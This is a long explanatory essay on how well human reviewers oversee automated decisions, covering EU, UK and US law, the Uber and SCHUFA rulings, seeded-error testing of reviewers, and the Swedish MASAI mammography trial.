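A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but cited trade secrecy when she asked what had gone into hers. It said that its clients made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

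The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The CJEU reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could get around Article 22 by splitting the work. The agency would owe the applicant no explanation because it had only prepared the decision, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

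The judgment makes it harder to pass off an automated score as a bank employee's decision, but its test is how much the score influences lenders, not how well anyone checks it. Staff who rarely change a result, like the counsellors in Poland's job centres, are probably drawing strongly on the software. A bank whose staff often changed scores, but were no more likely to change wrong scores than correct ones, could argue that it doesn't draw strongly on them, even though the changes wouldn't protect applicants from errors.

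### Uber's reviewers in Kraków

Uber used software with dozens of rules to detect fraud by drivers. Two members of its risk team then made the final decision to deactivate an account, according to *Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati. Under internal rules, they had to consider other facts as well as the software's findings. WageIndicator's *March 2021* reports that an Amsterdam court accepted this process as human intervention in 2021 because the two employees had the final say.

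The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. Uber hadn't explained how its staff influenced the decisions to deactivate three drivers' accounts, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the drivers, so it found that the deactivations were made by automated processing alone. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team in Kraków spoke to a blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the court's conclusion that the reviews were not much more than a "purely symbolic act".

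The court reached the opposite conclusion about a fourth driver, whom Uber had interviewed before deactivating the account. An interview is a sensible sign of real review because it gives the reviewer information that the software lacks. But a company could interview drivers from a script and still deactivate every one. The court required evidence that the human had some influence, but it did not ask whether the drivers had committed fraud or how often the team cleared innocent ones.

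On the same day, the court ruled on a linked case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's drivers wanted to know about, among other things, a "fraud probability score", an earnings profile and how Ola allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator. The court upheld their appeal too, according to Fountain Court. Uber's drivers didn't get an explanation immediately after winning, though. An Amsterdam court later ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to give two of them meaningful information about their dismissals, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from ADCU, a union that helped bring the case.

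In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for deactivating drivers' accounts without any human intervention. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French regulator that worked on the case, these included temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. A temporary block can therefore count as a significant decision, because the driver loses income before anyone looks at the case.

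Uber plans to appeal. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that its policies include human review (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That count leaves out the fraud suspensions and the other years between 2018 and 2022 that the case covers. The regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover. Since the regulator found no human intervention at all, its decision doesn't settle how much review would have been enough.

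### What regulators expect of a reviewer

European guidelines on Article 22, quoted by the UK's ICO in 2019, require a reviewer with the "appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". The reviewer should also assess all the relevant data. The ICO added that reviewers must not routinely apply the system's recommendation.

Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) explains that, for the ICO, decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Routine agreement alone isn't enough, because it may only mean that the system is good. Organisations should also make reviewers confident that they won't be penalised for overriding the system.

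Human review of the Home Office's immigration tool may not meet this standard, because officials who accept a recommendation don't have to record why. Requiring a reason for every decision would solve that problem, though a reviewer in a hurry could paste in the same sentence each time.

In July 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority published guidance advising reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Such guidance matters because there are few court rulings, but it isn't binding in the way a statute or judgment is.

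### Britain's new definition

Under UK law, a decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* introduced this wording, which has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone judging it must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. With Parliament's approval, ministers can declare that a certain kind of case does or doesn't have meaningful human involvement, so they could decide whether cursory reviews count.

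The Act also makes it less important whether a decision is solely automated. Organisations can now automate many significant decisions without one of the old exceptions, as long as they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and have a person intervene on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as information about health. The ICO describes the change as going "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*.

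A lender therefore has less reason to hire someone to click on every refusal. But more people may have to ask for a human review to get one, and many won't ask.

For the intelligence services, the Act sets a much lower standard. A decision falls outside the rules on "entirely automated" processing if the process includes an opportunity for a human to accept, reject or influence it, so an override button would seem to be enough even if nobody uses it.

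For everyone else, the test in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* is whether a human can really influence the decision before it applies, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Many employers may be failing this test. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO found recruiters need more safeguards than they appear to have, and the ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) mentions evidence of inconsistent practice.

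Organisations are still waiting for the ICO's final guidance. The ICO published a draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026 and planned to finish it that summer. On 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, isn't expected to take effect until 2027, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*.

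### Duties on both the maker and the user

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, public benefits and policing, even if a human makes the final decision. The company that develops a system (the "provider") can avoid most of these duties if the system doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only does preparatory work. This exception never applies to systems that profile people.

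Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The reviewer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system at all
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A hospital that puts an untrained receptionist in charge of overseeing a well-designed system can't blame the software company. The software company must still provide an interface that shows reviewers what they need to see, however expert they are.

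The Act also requires providers to state their systems' accuracy, which could help reviewers decide how suspicious to be. But it sets no minimum catch rate or time per case. Regulators might interpret "support" to include enough time, or "effectively" to require evidence that review works, but deployers can't yet know whether they will.

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check adds little if both people tend to miss the same errors. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, border and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate, and these authorities are the most likely to arrest or turn away the wrong person.

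None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. But Article 14 already influences how regulators interpret the GDPR. The Dutch Data Protection Authority uses it in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) to help explain what human intervention is for.

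### American rules

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so the standard depends on the state and the subject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), which concerned COMPAS risk scores, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said judges may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who considers a score must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling still stands in Wisconsin.

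The scores must come with written warnings, including one that studies have questioned whether such tools rate too many minority defendants as high-risk. A judge can't tell from the warnings which scores are wrong, and a warning about bias made no difference in the European Commission's experiment with recruiters and bankers. Judges must also state other reasons for a sentence, but they can usually find some, so the stated reasons don't show how much the score mattered.

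California's privacy regulations have a more precise definition. They cover technology that replaces human decision-making, or substantially replaces it, in significant decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and healthcare. A human counts as involved only if they:

- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

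These regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions. A business whose reviewers meet all three conditions doesn't have to notify people about the technology or let them opt out. Businesses therefore still have an incentive to add a reviewer, although a reviewer who only clicks to approve isn't enough. An earlier draft also covered technology that substantially helps a human decide, which would have removed much of that incentive.

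California also has a health insurance law, in force since January 2025, that bars software from refusing, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another competent health professional can do that, after considering the patient's medical history and circumstances and the treating clinician's recommendation. Signing refusals in batches without opening the files, as former employees described at Cigna, would break this rule. Insurers must also periodically review how their software performs, but they don't have to check how many bad refusals their doctors catch. The law sets maximum times for decisions but no minimum. State insurance laws also generally don't cover employers that pay for their staff's healthcare directly.

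In September 2026, California banned employers from leaving firing decisions to AI alone. California laws normally take effect the following January. A ban on AI-only decisions can fail in the same way as a literal reading of the GDPR's Article 22, because a manager who only signs a list of names has technically taken part. How well the California law protects workers will depend on what it requires managers to do.

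Under a 2024 federal rule, healthcare providers and insurers that receive federal money must have a qualified human translator review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the language is complex or technical. The translator must be proficient in both languages and know any specialised vocabulary. A court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025, but not the review requirement.

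This should keep out volunteers who can't read the original, but it lets the hospital set the translator's deadline and pay. The professionals who missed many of the planted errors in Sarti and colleagues' study might all have qualified as reviewers under the federal rule.

### What each rule would let through

The table shows what the rules expressly require of the review once a person is present. It leaves out the ban on AI-only firing, which depends on how California defines the manager's role.

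| Rule | Competence | Information | Time | Authority | Proof of results | A failure it still permits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR Article 22, read literally | No | No | No | No | No | A click by reflex |
| European and UK guidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | A skilled reviewer with too many cases |
| Amsterdam ruling on Uber | No | An interview helped | No | No | Of influence, not accuracy | An interview that changes nothing |
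| UK Article 22A | No | No | No | No | No | A quick sign-off that ministers declare meaningful |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Yes | Yes | Only "support" | Yes | For the system, not the reviewer | A trained reviewer who catches few errors |
| *State v. Loomis* | No | Warnings about the tool | No | Yes | No | A judge who relies on the score but cites other reasons |
| California privacy regulations | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | A reviewer who studies the output and still accepts most errors |
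| California medical necessity law | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | For the software, not the doctor | A hurried look at the patient's file |
| Federal translation rule | Yes | No | No | No | No | A rushed edit that misses a wrong dose |

A review can meet nearly all of these requirements and still make decisions worse. The weaker reviewer in the earlier calculation raised errors from 50 per thousand to 54. She may still be qualified, well informed and free to disagree, and if so, most of these rules would count her involvement as real.

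The rules can also discourage organisations from using reviewers more effectively. The same reviewer did better when software sent her only the 100 outputs most likely to be wrong. But if the outputs are decisions about people, the other 900 are then solely automated, so under Article 22 the organisation needs a contract, a law or consent to justify them. If it relies on a contract or consent, the people affected gain the right to demand human intervention and contest the result. Article 22 doesn't give that right to someone whose case a reviewer has already approved.

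## Which arrangements make human review work?

None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to find out how many errors its reviewers catch. Airports have long had software that can do this, called threat image projection. It inserts prerecorded X-ray images of prohibited items, such as knives, into the images of real passengers' bags. The screener doesn't know which images contain a fake item and decides as usual whether to stop each bag. The software records whether the screener caught the fake and displays the result immediately, so that nobody searches the bag for it.

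The fake items are seeded errors, and the share that screeners stop is their catch rate for such items. Airports can't get this figure from real weapons because too few turn up. Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 1,000 outputs contain 10 errors and an organisation plants 40 more, errors rise from 1% to nearly 5% of what the reviewer sees. People miss a smaller share of targets when targets are more common, so the test may improve the review as well as measure it, though airports find too few real weapons to check whether it does.

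Airports can also use the records to study working conditions. The EU limits screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time, although the thesis *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how their performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for aviation security research, describes a study of airport records in which, when screeners were busy, the catch rate fell by 2% after ten minutes and then fell faster as the shift went on.

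Screeners can learn the patterns of the test. If the library of fake items is small, staff who see them every week may come to recognise a particular pistol at a particular angle and still miss a different pistol. The software can also leave unusual colours when it merges a fake item into the image of a bag. In a comparison of two merging methods, 12 screeners detected more threats with one method than with the other. A high score may therefore partly reflect skill at spotting fakes rather than real threats. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends using a large library of representative threats and allowing for how hard each image is.

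Outside airports, seeded errors need two further precautions. The test has to count false overrides, because a screener who stopped every bag would catch every fake item. This is easy at an airport, where nearly every bag without a fake item is harmless, but a benefits office would have to check whether the outputs its reviewers changed had been wrong. The office also needs a reliable way to withdraw the errors it plants, because a claimant loses money if a reviewer misses one and nobody removes it.

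### How many planted errors are enough?

Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, which is a catch rate of 60%. With so few errors, luck matters a lot. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives

0.6 ± 1.96·√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50)

or roughly 46% to 74%. A reviewer at the bottom of that range misses more than half of the errors, and one at the top misses about a quarter. If a colleague catches 35 of the 50, the manager still can't tell who is better, because the interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in the first reviewer's favour to 29 points in the colleague's.

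| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 30 | 46% to 74% |
| 200 | 120 | 53% to 67% |
| 370 | 222 | 55% to 65% |
| 1,000 | 600 | 57% to 63% |

A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day, one in a hundred of which contains a planted error, will take 25 working days to see 50 planted errors and about nine months to see 370. A team of ten would see 370 in under four weeks, so an organisation can learn whether its review works overall much sooner than it can learn which reviewers are good at it. The interval also accounts only for chance. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the test will overstate how many real errors reviewers catch, and making it larger won't correct that.

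### Ticking boxes or testing people

Regulators will have to decide whether to ask for evidence of this kind. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expect inspections under the EU's AI Act to fall between a checklist and an experiment. A checklist might cover whether the reviewer has been told about automation bias, has had training and has a stop button. An experiment would test whether reviewers overseeing the system for a set time noticed its errors, stepped in when necessary and overrode the outputs they should have.

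An organisation could meet every item on that checklist even if its reviewers caught no errors. Experiments can measure how many errors reviewers catch, but they need specialist staff, and the organisation may have to repeat them whenever the software or the reviewers change. Results from one workplace may not hold in another. For some requirements, such as fairness, people don't agree on which outputs are wrong, so there is no agreed set of errors to count.

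Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear enough result. Their position paper doesn't test this suggestion. A checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, and then no experiment would follow. A short seeded-error test would be most informative in offices where the paperwork looks fine, and it costs much less than a full experiment. Langer and colleagues also warn that without testable standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could defend whatever it had done as the best possible option. Standards bodies are still working on such standards.

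### Breast screening in Sweden

The best evidence that people and software can perform well together comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. It randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to one of two procedures (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

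The radiologists could see the score from the start. But the software hid its marks on suspicious areas until a radiologist switched them on, which radiologists were told to do only at the end of the reading. The highest-scoring 1% carried an extra warning, and radiologists were supposed to recall those women for further tests unless the warning was obviously false.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed between a clear screening and the next scheduled one. Radiologists missed some of them at screening, and others were not yet visible.

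| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%) with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an earlier analysis of roughly the first 80,000 women found a smaller increase that was not quite statistically significant. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have got better at working with the software as the trial went on.

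The result for interval cancers is less clear. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial narrowly met its aim of showing that AI didn't increase interval cancers by 20% or more, but it didn't show that AI reduces them. Lund University, which ran the trial, published an announcement, *AI support in breast cancer screening*, that has "Fewer missed cancer cases" in its title and gives the 12% without mentioning this uncertainty.

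Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. The totals were 420 with AI and 355 without, although two randomly chosen groups of this size should have had about the same number of cancers. Most of the difference is probably cancers that the standard procedure would have found at a later screening, since most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. A few may have been so slow-growing that they would never have done any harm, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. Only longer follow-up can show how much the women gained.

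The radiologists often decided against recalling women the software had flagged. It gave 3,800 women the top score, but the radiologists recalled only 1,110 women in all, including just 39% of those with the software's extra warning. Recalling everyone with the top score would have caused at least 3,462 false alarms, because screening found only 338 cancers in the whole AI group. The trial had no group screened by AI alone with a carefully chosen threshold, so we can't tell whether the radiologists made fewer mistakes than such a system would have.

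### Why the result doesn't transfer to quick approvals

The saving reported in MASAI was in the number of readings. Most mammograms got one reading instead of two, and nobody asked the radiologists to get through each image in a few seconds. A company might overlook this and cite MASAI as proof that a human in the loop can work faster with AI and miss less.

The radiologists also did the original task themselves, looking for cancer in the image before using the AI's marks to check for anything they had overlooked. A reviewer who has seconds to approve a finished decision can't do that. Cigna's doctors, for example, reportedly never opened the patient's file.

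The radiologists had other advantages too. Fourteen of the 16 read more than 3,500 screening examinations a year. All of them could send a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decided together, which happened for 3.8% of the women. They made the final decision, and could learn from the tests on recalled women whether their suspicion had been right. The trial tested these conditions together, with one company's AI and one make of mammography machine in one part of Sweden, so it can't show which of them an organisation could safely leave out.

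### Sending only the risky cases to people

The software in MASAI decided whether a mammogram got one human reading or two. Many proposals for sorting cases go further and leave some with no human reviewer. Kasneci and Kasneci, for example, recommend automating an AI agent's low-risk actions, having a person confirm medium-risk ones using evidence shown to them, and requiring independent verification for high-risk ones. This would reduce approval requests, which should help with approval fatigue. The recommendation is untested, however, and depends on the software classifying each action's risk correctly.

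Mammography gives some idea of what a sorting step can hide. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared two versions of an AI model on past screening images. MASAI used the older version, 1.7.

| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found at screening that got the top score | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers that got the top score | 45.0% | 44.5% |

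The newer version was better at picking out the cancers that radiologists had found anyway, but no better at picking out interval cancers, which came to light later. Under MASAI's rule, more than half of the interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Some weren't visible yet, so a second reader wouldn't have helped. But an organisation that judged the software by the errors its reviewers already catch would think the update had solved much of the problem.

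A low score can also make the reviewer less careful. MASAI's designers wanted the score to make radiologists more likely to suspect cancer in high-scoring images and less likely to raise false alarms in low-scoring ones. Signal detection theory recommends this adjustment when errors are more common in one group than in another. But a cancer with a low score then gets fewer readers, and they are less likely to suspect it. Radiologists in the AI group found 31 invasive lobular cancers, a type that can be hard to see on a mammogram, compared with 40 in the group without AI, although a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

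To find out what the sorting misses, an organisation has to check some of the cases it clears. Suppose software handles 10,000 decisions and sends 1,000 of them to reviewers. The organisation picks 300 of the other 9,000 at random, has experts examine them thoroughly and finds no errors. Even if 1% of the 9,000 were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no errors about one time in twenty, so as many as 90 wrong decisions could remain. That may be acceptable if the errors are minor, but the organisation needs a much larger sample if each one cuts off somebody's income.

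### What a second reviewer adds

The traditional way to catch one reviewer's mistakes is to add a second reviewer. Many breast screening programmes, including Germany's, have two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and sometimes hold a conference to settle the result, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Even so, German screening found only about 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, according to programme data cited in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

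Radiologists can't be blamed for every cancer that screening misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. Knowing that a cancer followed makes signs easier to see, so 37 is probably an overestimate of the avoidable misses.

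The search model used earlier shows when a second reviewer is worth paying for. In that example, a reviewer with two minutes per output catches 69% of errors, and there are 20% that the reviewer wouldn't recognise however long the search lasted. Suppose a second reviewer also spends two minutes and is blind to the same 20%. Together they catch

0.8 × (1 − e^(−2) × e^(−2)) = 0.8 × (1 − e^(−4)) ≈ 79%

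which is exactly what the first reviewer would catch alone in four minutes. If the two were likely to overlook different errors, so that each had a separate 69% chance of catching any given one, they would catch about 90%. A second reviewer with the same blind spot is simply a more complicated way of buying time.

Colleagues often share blind spots because they have had the same training and see the same screen, where an error the software missed is highlighted for neither of them. The second reviewer may also see the first one's answer and go along with it. An organisation can hide the first answer or choose a second reviewer with different knowledge. Subject specialists and translators, for example, tended to catch different errors in the same texts. An organisation can also use the software as an extra reader. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing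 the AI's result, so they could not rely on it, and a high AI score sent the case to a conference even if neither radiologist had suspected anything. *AI software as a third reader* reports that this found more cancers than the conventional procedure.

Two reviewers may each work less carefully because the other is there. Gaube and colleagues mapped the oversight of a hiring system and noticed that having two official overseers risked leaving neither feeling responsible. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric identification could have the same problem. Recording the two answers separately would help, since a manager could then see whether the second person ever catches anything the first missed.

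### Making the organisation prove its case first

All of these arrangements assume that the organisation should be using the system at all. Green wants government agencies to write a report, before they use an algorithm, explaining why it suits the decision, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Some uses would be banned however accurate the algorithm was. For the others, Green considers how much individual judgment the decision needs and how far rigorous, open testing has shown that the algorithm can be trusted.

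| | Decision needs little individual judgment | Decision needs a lot of individual judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, with the algorithm's help if research shows a benefit | Only people |

If the plan includes human oversight, the agency would have to show that the oversight works, and Green would presume it doesn't until there is evidence. He suggests testing the system first with members of the public, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then with the staff who would use it. After the launch, the agency would keep monitoring how staff respond, for instance by checking whether they override the system more often for one racial group.

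When Green made this proposal, he knew of no policy that required such tests in advance. Public approval has a precedent in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where since 2018 city departments have had to publish a report on a surveillance technology and get the city council's permission before using it. Requiring evidence is the stronger half of the plan, because it would have exposed arrangements like the five-minute interviews in Polish job centres before a third of unemployed people ended up in the lowest group. Public approval is a more doubtful safeguard against errors, since a council can approve a bad system as easily as an agency can. Green proposes it for the sake of democratic control, and it should be judged on that.

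The legal scholar Johann Laux starts from a similar suspicion of reviewers. In a 2024 article, he argues for "institutionalised distrust", an idea from democratic theory. Democracies guard against incompetent or dishonest officials by limiting their terms, making them explain their decisions and letting courts overrule them. Laux would apply the same distrust to human oversight, which might mean rotating reviewers, having them decide some cases jointly and letting the people affected challenge the result. His principles are also untested, and they can conflict with other things that seem to help. Rotating reviewers, for example, gives them less time to build the experience that made some of the radiologists and translators in the experiments better at catching errors.

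Gaube and colleagues' framework, which Laux helped develop, divides oversight into at least three layers. In the first, people correct individual outputs as they appear. In the second, developers or managers look for patterns across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system. In the third, compliance staff enforce the law and the organisation's contracts. The second layer deals with a problem that no front-line reviewer can solve. Someone reviewing a month of Dutch childcare applications, for example, could have seen that the model was picking out people without Dutch citizenship.

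The framework comes with a template for recording who monitors what, who may intervene and how. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automatic insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it showed where responsibilities were unclear. They didn't measure whether using it helped anyone catch more errors. A well-completed template has the same limitation as a checklist, so an organisation would still have to test its reviewers.

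### The cost of doing it properly

The MASAI trial took almost five years from enrolling its first women in April 2021 to publishing its main result in January 2026, and by then researchers were already studying a newer version of the software. Most organisations will not wait that long, and waiting isn't always the cautious choice. If a new system would prevent 100 wrong decisions a month, delaying it for a six-month evaluation lets 600 of them happen, but if it would cause 100 a month, the delay prevents 600. An agency doesn't know which is the case until it has tested the system, so there is a good argument for starting with a small trial and expanding it if the early results are good.

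Careful review also costs money and makes people wait. A family that needs a benefit payment this week may be worse off with a flawless decision next month. Organisations with tight budgets tend to keep reviewers but give them less time for each case, which leaves oversight in name only.

They could instead replace the check of each decision with audits of a random sample. For the lender in the last section, five-minute checks of all 100,000 decisions would cost €300,000 a year. At the same €36 an hour, experts could spend half an hour on each of 2,000 randomly chosen decisions for €36,000. With a 5% error rate, they would find about 100 errors and could estimate that the true rate was between 4% and 6%. The other 4,900 wrong decisions would stand unless the lender traced their causes. But if a quarter of the errors came from one fault, such as treating a one-off payment as monthly pay, the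 lender could fix it, rerun the affected cases and correct about 1,250 decisions.

Appeals would have to deal with much of the rest, which won't work if as few people appeal as Cigna expected. An organisation that drops individual review should therefore make appeals easy and give them to someone with time to read the file. In the EU, it must also qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22. Audits and appeals come too late for irreversible harm. If reviewers can't keep up with a system that selects bombing targets, the remedies are to slow it down or not to use it.

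Britain has gone further by moving responsibility away from the human. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car can be authorised as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone watching the road. The company behind it is then responsible to the regulator for how it drives, and commits a crime if it withholds important safety information or gives false information. The person in the driver's seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself. Lawmakers therefore stopped relying on a passenger with nothing to do to notice a pedestrian in time. The protection wouldn't have covered Rafaela Vasquez, because Uber was testing an unfinished system and paying her to watch the road.

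In 2025 the government planned to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how well this works. The weak point may be the handover, when the car asks the person to take over. Once the notice period ends, that person is responsible for the driving again. In the research that Wagner cites, drivers needed 30 to 40 seconds to regain adequate control. If the notice is shorter than that, the Act will still leave some drivers to blame for crashes they had little chance of preventing.
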